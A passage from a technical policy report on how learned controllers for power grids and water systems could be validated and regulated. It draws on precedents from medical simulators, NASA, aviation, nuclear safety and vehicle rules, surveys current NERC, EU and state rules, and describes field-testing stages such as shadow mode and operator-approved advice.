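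G is the glucose concentration, G₀ is its resting level, X is the current effect of insulin, R is the rate at which glucose arrives from food, V is the volume it spreads through, and p describes how fast glucose returns to its resting level without extra insulin. The actual simulator has more equations, but it also represents each patient as a set of parameter values. The developers drew these values at random from a joint distribution to create 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

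According to *Diabetes Technology*, the simulator computes a day of treatment in under two seconds, so a controller can treat all 300 simulated patients for a day in ten minutes. Testing on many simulated patients resembles testing a water pump controller on several calibrated models of the same town. Simulation also allows tests that would be unethical on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures and meals the patient forgot to announce.

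Even after regulators accepted the simulator, a controller still had to be tested on people before it could be sold. Patek, Bequette and colleagues (2009) designed a standard simulated test, described in *In silico preclinical trials*, to help developers obtain approvals such as an investigational device exemption, which is permission to start a study on people. By October 2008, the University of Virginia (2008) had tried its system on five patients, and three more had taken part in a parallel study in Padova. In early clinical tests, there were 5 night-time episodes of hypoglycemia under closed-loop control, compared with 23 under ordinary treatment. Brown and colleagues reported a larger six-month trial of 168 people in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Those with a closed-loop system spent 71 percent of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61 percent, while the control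 group stayed at 59 percent.

The human trials also exposed an error in the simulator. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that the accepted version had fallen behind the closed-loop trials, and *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that it underestimated hypoglycemia. Tuning the old parameters was not enough, so the developers had to add two mechanisms: below a certain glucose level, insulin acts more strongly than the 2008 equations allowed, and the body releases glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the revised version, which the developers submitted to the FDA in 2013.

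The simulator was therefore least accurate in the range where a controller could do the most harm, and grid models tend to have the same weakness. Because the simulator had replaced only the animal trials, the error was found in small, supervised studies, where staff could give a patient sugar.

A longer-lasting gap was that the 2008 and 2013 versions produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, although real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues corrected this in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2018), a decade after the simulator's acceptance. They described the change as extending its "domain of validity" from a single meal to a single day. Using the first version to test a week of unattended operation would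 have gone well beyond what its validation supported.

The precedent is less favourable to grids in one respect, because a national grid does not belong to a large population of similar systems. Millions of people have type 1 diabetes, so each trial adds data about a population that future patients belong to.

### NASA's graded factors

NASA wrote its standard for simulations in response to engineers using a model outside its validation domain. In January 2003, insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris its developers had used to calibrate it. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted this because it usually overestimated damage from small debris. The shuttle broke up on re-entry and all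 seven astronauts died.

*The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Steele, 2007) traces the standard to findings after the Columbia accident that misapplied models can lead to wrong decisions. The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements. Like the medical guidance, it combines the simulation's influence on a decision with the consequence of a wrong decision, and it rates each on a five-level scale. If a simulation is the only information behind a decision, all the requirements should apply once the possible consequence reaches the middle level, which includes minor injuries. If ample test data from the real system exist, managers have to consider the requirements only when the consequence could be catastrophic.

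NASA then has assessors grade the evidence from 0 to 4. Five factors cover how the model was developed: its data, verification, validation, technical review and process management. Six more cover a particular use of the model, including how well the user knows the uncertainty of the results and how closely the use resembles earlier ones. The validation grades apply quite naturally to a grid model.

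| Grade | What NASA requires for validation | What it could mean for a regional voltage model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, over the full range of operation | Matching recordings for every kind of fault that the controller may meet |
| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over a significant part of the range | Matching recordings for most depths and durations of voltage dip |
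| 2 | Some important outputs match a representative system at points within the range | A few matching recordings of moderate faults, perhaps from a similar region |
| 1 | The concept behind the model is correct and sufficient for the problem | The model includes every protection function that matters |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | An important protection function is missing |

A model has to satisfy grade 1 before it can receive a higher grade. If a solar plant can trip on a function that the model lacks, the model stays at 0 for that use, however many recordings it matches. NASA also warns against combining the factors into one score, so perfect verification can't make up for poor validation. A model can also receive a grade by matching a more detailed model that already has that grade. This provision needs care on a grid, because an EMT model with unverified settings would not qualify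 as the more detailed model.

The standard does not set a minimum grade for every use. Each NASA programme sets its own criteria, and a technical authority within NASA approves them. A utility would need a similarly independent approver. Otherwise, the team that wants to install the controller could also decide that a grade of 2 is good enough.

### An optimized controller for aircraft

Designing a medical device or spacecraft part doesn't usually involve a search that can exploit weaknesses in the model used to test it. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is more like a learned controller because its rules come from an optimization that no engineer could have done by hand. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to replace an older system whose rules engineers wrote. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot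 to climb, descend or hold the current vertical speed.

The developers divided possible encounters into a large number of states s, defined by the relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time left before they meet and the advice already given. They then computed the lowest achievable expected cost from each state,

J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ],

where a is the advice, c its immediate cost and P the probability of the next state s′. A near-collision costs a great deal, and an unnecessary alert costs a little. The program works backwards from the moment when the aircraft meet and stores the results in a table, which the system consults during flight.

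The model behind the table was deliberately simple, so the developers tested the table in a separate simulator. Lincoln Laboratory had built statistical models of encounters from a large archive of US radar recordings. A test program drew millions of encounters from them and computed the risk ratio,

P(near-collision with the system) / P(near-collision without it).

The developers adjusted the penalties and repeated the process until the system gave fewer unnecessary alerts and had a lower risk than its predecessor. Because they also used the encounter simulator to choose the final version, it is a less independent test. Other methods, such as adaptive stress testing, can find problems that random encounters might miss. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues used mathematical proofs to find situations in which an early version gave unsafe advice even though safe advice was available.

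The FAA began flight tests in 2013, and an industry standard for the system followed in 2018. Flights can show whether the sensors, radio links and displays work together, though they can't measure a tiny collision risk. They can also show whether pilots react as the simulator assumes. Simulations of the older system commonly assumed that a pilot responds after five seconds. If many pilots took ten, the risk ratio would be wrong no matter how many encounters the program had simulated.

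Grid operators could copy the encounter models most easily for small, frequent disturbances. Radar records ordinary air traffic continuously, and an encounter between two aircraft can be described with only a few numbers. Routine power-line faults could supply similar statistics on the depth and duration of voltage dips. Large cascades are too rare and involve too much equipment for the same approach.

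### Reactor accidents and the 59-run rule

Nuclear engineers have to show by calculation that a reactor would survive an accident. In US reactors, for example, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after a coolant pipe breaks. In 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published Regulatory Guide 1.203, which describes its preferred process for developing and assessing the models used in these calculations. The process has 20 steps in four groups, followed by a decision on whether the model is adequate.

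In the first group, the developer defines the accident and the quantities that matter, such as the peak fuel temperature. Experts then rank the physical processes that influence those quantities, because a model needs the most evidence about processes that could change the result. In the second group, the developer assembles experimental data. In the third, the developer builds the model, and in the fourth, tests its parts and then the whole.

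The experiments come in two types. A separate-effects test isolates one process, such as steam cooling a hot rod. An integral test runs a whole accident in a smaller copy of the plant. In the best-known series, engineers at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho repeatedly drained coolant from a real 50 MW reactor between 1978 and 1985.

A small copy is useful only if it behaves like the large plant. Water of volume V with heat capacity c per unit of volume warms at the rate

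dT/dt = P / (cV)

when it absorbs power P. A facility with a fiftieth of the water and a fiftieth of the power therefore heats up at the same speed as the full plant. But if it keeps the full height, its vessel is about seven times narrower and has seven times as much wall per litre of water, so it loses heat through the walls too quickly. The NRC's process requires the developer to identify such distortions and estimate their effect.

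Even a good model has uncertain inputs, such as the exact power level and the size of the break. Many engineers handle these with a rule based on a 1941 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. They draw every uncertain input at random from its estimated range, run the accident 59 times and take the highest peak temperature. Let q be the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. Each run has a 95 percent chance of staying below q, so the chance that all 59 do is

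0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The highest of the 59 results is therefore at or above q with slightly more than 95 percent confidence. If that result is below the legal limit, then, with the same confidence, so are the results of at least 95 percent of possible runs. With 58 runs, the chance that every result falls below q would be 0.051, just above the 0.05 allowed. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain, so the rule is popular for slow programs.

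A certifier could apply this method to a voltage controller by drawing relay thresholds, demand and delays at random. If each run records only the largest limit violation anywhere on the network, 59 runs are enough even with thousands of buses. But after 59 clean runs, the controller could still fail in up to 5 percent of cases, which is far too many when a failure could cause a blackout. By the rule of three, reducing that to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs, which is practical with a fast simulator.

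The rule covers only the inputs that analysts vary, over the ranges they estimate. Suppose the highest of 59 results is 1,100°C, but the program computes every peak 150°C too low because it misrepresents how steam cools the fuel. The true peak would be 1,250°C, which is over the limit, and repeating the 59 runs would not reveal the error. Experiments in test facilities are meant to find such errors, so copying the 59-run rule without them would leave out the more important half of the process.

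### Simulated driving

Carmakers have a similar problem with rare situations but can repeat most of them on a test track. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. It allows simulation as part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows how the results correlate with physical tests, but it also requires some track tests that simulation can't replace.

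Later rules describe in more detail how to assess the simulator. An EU regulation of 2022 on fully automated vehicles and UN Regulation 171 of 2024 on driver assistance both include a credibility assessment of the "virtual toolchain", their term for the simulator and its models and data. Manufacturers must document the team's experience, the origin of the data, the model's assumptions and limits, verification, validation and uncertainty. The list closely resembles NASA's factors. The UN's forum for vehicle rules planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026 that combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring in service.

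An assessor who doubts a simulation of an emergency stop can ask for ten real stops the same afternoon. A power utility can run similar tests on a single inverter, but it cannot stage the loss of a major transmission line on the hottest day of the year.

### A voltage controller in nine steps

A hypothetical example shows how the medical steps would work. A utility wants a learned controller to choose reactive-power settings every five minutes for ten solar plants in one region.

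The utility asks whether voltages will stay between 95 and 105 percent of nominal while all lines are in service, and whether every plant will stay connected for the next ten minutes if one line fails. It asks these two questions instead of whether the controller is safe.

**Context of use.** For the first question, the utility will combine a power flow model with three months of field operation, in which the learned and conventional controllers run on alternate days. For the second, it has only a dynamic simulation.

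**Model risk.** In ordinary operation, the simulator's influence is moderate and the consequence is low, because operators have time to correct a bad voltage. After a line failure, the influence is as high as it can be, and plants that disconnect could set off a collapse like the Iberian one. Use in ordinary operation might therefore rate as low to medium risk, and use after a line failure as high.

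For ordinary operation, the utility compares a year of computed voltages with measurements. For line failures, it plans to read relay settings on site, test each type of inverter on a bench and replay recorded faults. Because the risk is high, it aims for recordings that cover the full range of voltage dips in its test scenarios.

**Adequacy of the plan.** The plants' relays should trip at 110 percent, and the highest voltage in the simulated line failures is 107 percent. An error of three percentage points could therefore change whether the simulation shows the relays tripping. Before collecting any data, the utility decides to accept errors of up to 1.5 points.

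In ordinary operation, the computed voltages are within 0.4 points of the measured ones. For line failures, the utility finds only four usable recordings, none with a dip below 75 percent of nominal, and the error reaches 2.5 points. Staff also find that relays at three plants trip at 108 percent. The evidence supports using the simulation for ordinary operation but not for line failures.

The utility lets the learned controller run while all lines are in service and switches to the conventional controller when a line fails. But the conventional controller would have to start from the voltages set by the learned controller. If those were near 105 percent, the region would enter the emergency with less room below the relay thresholds than it used to have. The utility therefore also limits the learned controller to 103 percent, the highest voltage the conventional controller normally allows.

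The medical framework has no factor for whether a developer optimized the product in the same simulator used to test it. For a learned controller, that matters as much as the number of recordings. FDA lets developers define their own factors, so the utility could add one that grades how independent the test simulator is from the training simulator. The lowest grade would be for testing in the training simulator itself, the next for a second simulator that uses the same data, and the highest for a separately built simulator with settings read on site.

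### What a utility could copy

The paperwork is the easiest part to adopt. Any utility could write down the question, the context of use and an acceptable error before testing a controller, and an outside reviewer could grade the evidence on NASA's scale. These steps prevent a team from deciding afterward that a poor match is close enough, but they don't produce new measurements.

Infrastructure operators can run some purpose-built experiments. Bench tests of inverters correspond to the nuclear industry's separate-effects tests. A microgrid that can disconnect from the main grid can serve as a small integral test, although it has the same kind of scaling problem as a model reactor. Its generators have little inertia, so its frequency changes much faster after a fault than a continental grid's would. Water utilities can experiment more easily because they can isolate a district, open hydrants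 and stop a pump at night, with tankers or a second main as backup.

Reactors, insulin pumps and pairs of aircraft also have clear boundaries, and their designers control or can measure most of what lies inside. A transmission grid includes equipment that belongs to thousands of owners, who may change it without telling the modeller. A utility can come closer to a bounded system by starting with one feeder or water district and limiting how much the controller can change voltages or pressures outside it.

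Access to the models may be the hardest part of these regulators' approach to copy. The NRC's staff can examine a developer's simulation program in detail and simulate accidents in their own. On power grids, manufacturers often supply inverter models as sealed files to protect their control software, so neither the utility nor a certifier can see which protection functions are missing from the model. Utilities could use connection and purchase contracts to require the installed settings, a sample inverter for bench tests, and a copy of the learned controller that an assessor can run in a simulator the assessor chooses.

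In the diabetes case, FDA let simulation replace one stage of testing, but developers still had to try each controller on a few closely monitored patients afterward. This suggests that a utility could let a controller that passes in simulation skip some laboratory work and begin a trial on one feeder, with the conventional controller ready to take over.

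## What current rules ask of AI controllers

Utilities do not need prior approval from a regulator to use a learned controller on a North American power grid, whereas companies need FDA approval before they can sell an automatic insulin controller in the United States. Utilities must still comply with rules on reliability, cybersecurity and equipment models, but none of these rules deals specifically with learned controllers. Which rules apply depends mainly on where the controller acts.

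### Three places on the North American grid

NERC has written about AI mostly as an opportunity. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, lists voltage control and stability control among the possible uses and suggests that AI could adjust protection settings automatically. NERC calls this view preliminary and took the list from public material, including a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated text. It proposed no standard for AI. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations gives advice that utilities are not required to follow.

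NERC's reliability standards don't cover a learned voltage controller that a utility installs on a neighbourhood power line, unless the controller also affects the high-voltage grid, because NERC's authority excludes local distribution. Oversight falls mainly to the state's utility regulator.

If an AI controller runs a large solar plant, the plant's owner must give planners a model of its voltage control. Under the first version of NERC's standard MOD-026, the owner must show that the model's response matches a recording of a real voltage change from a staged test or a disturbance. This comes close to a validation rule for simulators, but one recording can satisfy it, and planners check the model's accuracy without judging whether the controller is safe. If a change alters the plant's response, the owner has 180 days to supply new data or a plan for verifying the model. A controller retrained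 daily, like the one in DeepMind's trials with Trane, would go through about 180 versions in that time.

The third place is a transmission control room, where NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards apply. They sort computer systems into low, medium and high impact. For high-impact systems, CIP-010-4 requires a utility, where technically feasible, to test software changes before installing them. If the utility uses a test environment, it must also document how that environment differs from the live system. A certifier would want the same record for a digital twin. But the CIP test is meant to check whether a change weakens security controls such as passwords and malware protection, so a controller could pass it and still choose voltages that disconnect every solar plant in the region.

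FERC extended these rules in March 2026. It approved 11 updated standards that make it easier to run control software on virtual machines, and required intrusion detection for low-impact systems, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. FERC has also directed NERC to address supply chain risks in its standards, which could affect vendors of learned controllers. None of these measures addresses how well a controller performs.

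### The closest thing to prior approval

NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, requires approval before operation. A remedial action scheme detects "predetermined" conditions on the grid and responds automatically, for example by tripping a generator or disconnecting customers. Its owner must submit the design and a summary of the supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid in real time. The coordinator has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve any objections before putting the scheme into service. Changing the scheme's logic, except to correct an error, requires another review.

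A learned controller that disconnects customers across a region after a fault, as the HADREC project planned, might well count as such a scheme. Its developers could object that it responds to whatever state it encounters rather than to predetermined conditions. A controller that only moves the taps at its own substation is exempt. Even where the standard applies, it sets no accuracy requirement for the simulations behind the studies. MOD-033 requires planners to compare their grid models with recorded events, but nobody has to test a controller in a model that has passed such a comparison.

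NERC's standards require control room staff in real-time operating positions to hold a certificate, which they earn by passing an exam. There is no equivalent exam for software that does part of their work.

NERC is reviewing its security standards for gaps. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the emerging risks the review covers. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, said the operating environment is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development", according to the American Public Power Association. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed parallel "100-series" of CIP standards as better suited to cloud computing and outside vendors. These standards might apply to a utility that ran its controller in a vendor's cloud, as Google did with its cooling software.

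Regulators have moved faster on AI as a consumer of electricity than on AI as a controller. On 16 July 2026, FERC made NERC's end-of-year deadline for data center standards binding, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposals in November. These standards cover the electricity that AI computing draws, not the AI software a utility itself uses.

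### New York's inventory

State regulators are first finding out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report within 60 days every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies and procedures. The order only opens an inquiry, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. After this first report, utilities must report twice a year, and the commission will use the reports to decide what regulations it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

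The order's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward goals that people set. The same inventory will therefore include demand forecasts and closed-loop voltage controllers, so the reports will be most useful if they state what each system is allowed to do. Regulators and utilities have so far mentioned uses such as outage prediction, inspections and customer service. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission worries about misconfiguration and "functional brittleness", among other risks, and will compare the utilities' procedures with accepted AI governance frameworks. Such frameworks typically cover responsibilities, documentation and risk management. A utility could have excellent procedures for all three and still test its controller in a simulator with the wrong relay settings.

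Connecticut may follow. In October 2026 the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked the utility regulator to investigate whether companies use AI to help manage electric, gas and water systems (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). They want details of each AI system, its level of human oversight and the protocols that govern it, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Tong said the extent of AI use by the state's utilities is not public.

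### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the AI system itself. Its high-risk categories include AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It is not entirely clear whether this includes a learned voltage controller.

The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people or property. A regional voltage controller could meet this definition, since a bad setting might start a blackout. But a recital (an explanatory passage that guides courts without binding them) describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. On this reading, the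 Act's category would exclude much of the software that can do the most damage, including the voltage controller, because a grid cannot function without voltage control. It would still include an AI system that monitors the controller.

If a controller is high-risk, its provider must manage foreseeable risks, keep technical documentation, and test the system before release against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy and make it robust to faults, which may include backup plans. People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and stop it in a safe state. A stop button would help with a pump scheduler but would be of little use during a collapse that takes 90 seconds.

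A provider may use simulation as part of this testing, and the Act does not explicitly require providers to compare the simulator with the real system. The "validation data" it requires are data for evaluating and tuning the trained model, and they could come from the same simulator as the training data. The Act also requires test data to be representative of the intended use and as free of errors as possible. An authority could argue that data from a simulator with wrong relay thresholds fail this requirement.

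Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. This is neither legal approval nor independent assessment, as defined earlier, although authorities can later inspect the documents and order corrections. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe a daily retraining routine once and then deploy hundreds of versions without a new assessment.

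The Act also creates regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. They are open to infrastructure systems and are separate from the EU-funded test facilities for energy AI. Providers can also run real-world tests outside a sandbox for up to six months, with one extension of the same length. An authority must approve the test plan, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Shadow mode and advice to operators easily meet this second condition. A closed-loop trial on one feeder might, because a tap change can be reversed, but a trial of emergency load shedding probably would not. Participants must also give informed consent, and it is unclear whether that means every customer on the feeder.

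None of the high-risk duties applies to this category yet. They were to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. Controllers already in service by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the harmonized standards. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management rather than simulators.

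The EU's 2016 connection code for generators is stricter about models. Owners of larger plants must supply simulation models if the grid operator asks for them, and must verify those models against the results of physical compliance tests. The operator can then run its own simulations and has a checked model of each plant, but not of how thousands of plants and customers respond together.

### Guidance from Britain, security agencies and nuclear regulators

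Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Ofgem, its energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025, covering governance, risk and staff skills. The guidance creates no new duties, and Ofgem considers the existing rules adequate.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published nonbinding guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarizes its four principles as understanding AI, considering its use, establishing governance, and building in safety oversight and failsafes. The agencies also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

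The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. They regard existing nuclear standards as a good starting point but note that nuclear plants have no AI-specific standards. Because the failure probability of an AI component is hard to estimate, they advise designers to consider what happens if it fails and to build the plant to stay safe in that case. The paper is guidance, but nuclear operators need a licence, so a regulator can demand evidence before allowing an AI system to affect reactor safety.

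### Water utilities

US water utilities face fewer rules on control software than grid companies do. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their automated controls every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. In 2023 the agency tried to add cybersecurity to the states' routine inspections, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued.

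The *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, a design guide published jointly by ten US states and Ontario, requires the most demanding evidence. Under its policy on treatment plants that run unattended, the plant must shut down automatically on any major alarm, and staff must be able to run everything by hand. Before the plant runs unattended, its owner must demonstrate the system for at least six months with a certified operator on duty and test each critical component. The policy does not address learning or cover the pumps and tanks elsewhere in the network, but it requires a field trial, which none of the AI-specific documents does.

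### How the rules compare

| Rule or guidance | Who decides | Evidence required or advised | Is simulation accepted? | Must the simulator be validated? | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-4 | Utility, subject to audit | Security test before a change | Yes, in a test environment | No, but the utility records differences from the live system | New test if the new weights count as a software change |
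| PRC-012-2 | Reliability coordinator | Design and summary of studies | Yes | No set test | Probably a new review |
| MOD-026-1 | Plant owner; planners review the model | Model that matches a recording | Yes | Yes, for the plant model | New data or a plan within 180 days if the response changes |
| New York order | No approval decision | Inventory and procedures | No test required | No | Covered only by regular reports |
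| EU AI Act, high-risk | Provider | Risk management, documents and tests | Yes | Not explicitly | New assessment unless planned in advance |
| Ofgem and CISA guidance | Utility | Governance, oversight and failsafes | Left to the utility | No binding test | Left to the utility |
| Nuclear regulators' paper | Regulator, through the plant's licence | Analysis of what happens if the AI fails | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |
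| Water works policy | State agency | Six months of operation and component tests | Not as a substitute | No | No specific rule |

### Are the existing duties enough?

Many in the industry would leave the rules roughly as they are. NAES, which provides services to power plants, argues that plants should review AI through the "same compliance lens" as other tools that affect reliability. Its main concern is whether people govern the tool's use and can trace and review its output. WXXI News reports that National Grid responded to New York's order by pointing to its existing policies and controls.

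Good arguments support this view. Limits on voltage and frequency apply whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network controls the equipment, and a utility that violates a NERC standard can face penalties of more than $1 million a day. The utility also knows its network better than any regulator. A separate approval process could delay useful software, and could discourage vendors from fixing faults if each fix required another review.

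But penalties work less well for rare disasters. Suppose a controller saves a utility $2 million a year but adds a 1 percent annual chance of a blackout that would cost customers $1 billion. The expected harm to customers is $10 million a year. If the utility would pay only $50 million in penalties and lawsuits, its own expected loss is $0.5 million a year, so installing the controller looks profitable. Even a conscientious utility may not know about this risk, because its simulator may not show it and years of normal operation would not reveal it.

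This is the main argument for approving the controller itself, at least where a mistake could spread beyond the utility's own customers. Regulators in New York and the petitioners in Connecticut have not called for such approval, since they are still asking what utilities have installed. An approval process would also need its own evidence. If the approver relied on test results from the developer's simulator, its decision would reflect that simulator's errors, and operators might watch the controller less closely because it had been approved.

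## Field evidence that simulation cannot supply

To avoid relying on a developer's simulator and its errors, an approver needs measurements from the real system. A utility can collect some of these before a learned controller acts on anything, then give the controller more authority in steps. Later steps expose customers to more risk but provide evidence that earlier steps cannot.

### Predictions filed before the event

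An engineer who has already seen the recording of an event can tune the model until its output matches. Registering the model and the acceptable error beforehand prevents this. The utility freezes the model, including every relay setting, and deposits a copy with an outside party, along with the error it will accept. After the next disturbance, the outside party runs the frozen model from the state of the grid just before the event and compares the result with the measurements. The utility does not have to predict the disturbance itself, such as which line lightning will strike.

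If a model passes ten registered events in a row, its chance of failing on a similar event is below 26 percent with 95 percent confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound holds only if the utility reports every event, because ten passes picked from 20 attempts would be very weak evidence.

For a planned test, modellers can register the predicted curve itself. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, regularly tests the western grid and publishes its plans. Its *Performance Validation & Noise Injection Staged Test Plans* lists a plan dated 15 May 2025 for a test on 3 June, so anyone with a model of the grid had 19 days to file a prediction.

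Registered predictions test the model under the old controller's actions, so they provide no evidence about how the grid would respond to actions that only the new controller would take.

### Probing the real system

Engineers can also disturb the grid on purpose. The Chief Joseph braking resistor in central Washington, a device for keeping the power system stable (Yang, 2009), can absorb 1,400 MW. In a test, operators switch it on for half a second, which makes generators in the north and south of the western grid swing against each other. Recorders across the region capture how quickly the swings die away.

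Engineers express the rate of decay as a damping ratio ζ. Each swing is smaller than the one before by the factor

exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²)),

which is 0.73 for a ζ of 5 percent. The planning models got this property wrong before the western grid broke apart in 1996, and a brake test measures it directly.

A gentler method adds a signal of ±20 MW to the power on the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles. *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests* reports that in 2005 and 2006 this roughly doubled the grid's natural noise and gave sharp information about its oscillations, with negligible interference. In Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025), the line carries the same 100-second pattern 12 times. Such a small signal is useful because averaging the repetitions preserves the grid's response to the pattern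 while cutting the noise by a factor of √12, or about 3.5.

Bonneville ran such tests every year from 1999 to 2024. For 2025 it planned one during the spring runoff, when hydropower is plentiful, and one in late summer, when thermal plants supply more of the power. The two tests cover quite different grid conditions, but both require a calm grid. A test may start only if the monitoring system shows no oscillations and the damping of the north-south swings is above 9 percent, or 5 percent when the line between British Columbia and Alberta is out of service. The test director can suspend it if the operators are busy or a disturbance has just pulled the frequency below 59.90 Hz.

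These rules protect customers, but they limit measurements to the range where models tend to be accurate. The hidden turbine controls in New York responded at 59.863 Hz, so a test under similar rules would probably not have revealed them.

### Shadow mode

A learned controller can run in shadow mode for a few weeks while the conventional controller still runs the equipment, which adds no risk for customers. This can show whether the learned controller copes with missing readings and responds in time, and how often it requests settings that the equipment can't deliver.

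The utility records the learned controller's choices but not their effects, because the conventional controller runs the grid. If the two agree in 97 percent of intervals, the learned controller's extra benefit and danger both lie in the other 3 percent, when its choices are not carried out.

Shadow mode also hides how small actions add up. At the solar plant whose relay trips at 108 percent of nominal voltage, a controller that raises the voltage by half a percentage point every five minutes would go from 102 percent to the trip point in an hour. In shadow mode, the conventional controller holds the voltage near 102 percent, so the log contains only repeated, harmless requests to move from 102 to 102.5 percent.

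The closest documented case on a large grid is a controller that varies the power on the Pacific DC Intertie to damp north-south swings. Engineers wrote its feedback rule, so it is not a learned controller, but its developers tested it in an order that would suit one. In *Open-loop testing results for the pacific DC intertie wide area damping controller*, Pierre, Wilches-Bernal and colleagues describe a first stage, after nearly a decade of simulation, analysis and system tests, in which the controller computed commands from live measurements without closing the loop. The team then injected known disturbances and checked whether the controller responded correctly (Pierre, 2018). This is more informative than passive shadow mode because the controller has to respond to disturbances, not just to normal grid conditions.

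### Advice that operators can reject

The utility can next show the controller's choices to operators, who accept or reject each one. Accepted choices change the real grid, so the utility can measure their effects. The reasons for rejection are also useful, since an operator may know about a repair crew or a faulty sensor that isn't represented in the model.

But the accepted cases are a biased sample of the controller's recommendations. Suppose operators reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and 10 of those 50 would have broken a voltage limit. One of the 950 they accept also breaks a limit. The logged rate is then about one violation per thousand, although the controller acting alone would have caused 11 violations in the same 1,000 cases.

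Operators may also check recommendations less carefully after hundreds of good ones. A utility can measure this by planting wrong recommendations in a training simulator and counting how many the operators catch.

### Closed-loop control within narrow limits

The damping controller first acted on the western grid in September 2016, about three years after Sandia National Laboratories, Montana Tech University and Bonneville started the project. It could change the line's power by at most 125 MW, about 4 percent of capacity. When the team switched in the Chief Joseph brake, damping of one north-south oscillation was 11.5 percent with the controller off and 16.0 percent with it on, according to the Department of Energy (2017). With the controller on, each swing was therefore 36 percent as large as the one before, instead of 48 percent. POWER Magazine reports further trials in May and June 2017.

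The team applied the same disturbance with and without the controller, so it could measure the controller's effect without relying on a model. But the grid was very well damped on those days, and the swings would have died out without the controller. The controller would be most valuable when damping is poor, and the brake tests do not cover that condition.

The developers added a supervisory system meant to keep the controller from doing harm. A watchdog circuit detected hardware failures and handled emergency stops. One program monitored delays and data quality and could switch to other measurement sites. A second, slower program estimated how close the control loop was to instability.

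Supervision is necessary because limiting the size of each action does not limit their combined effect. If a controller pushes back and forth at the grid's natural frequency, the swings can build up to about 1/(2ζ) times the response to a steady push of the same size, where ζ is the damping ratio. At a damping ratio of 5 percent, the swings would be ten times as large. A utility would also need to limit how often a learned controller may reverse itself, and to disconnect it automatically if oscillations grow.

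### A checker between the controller and the grid

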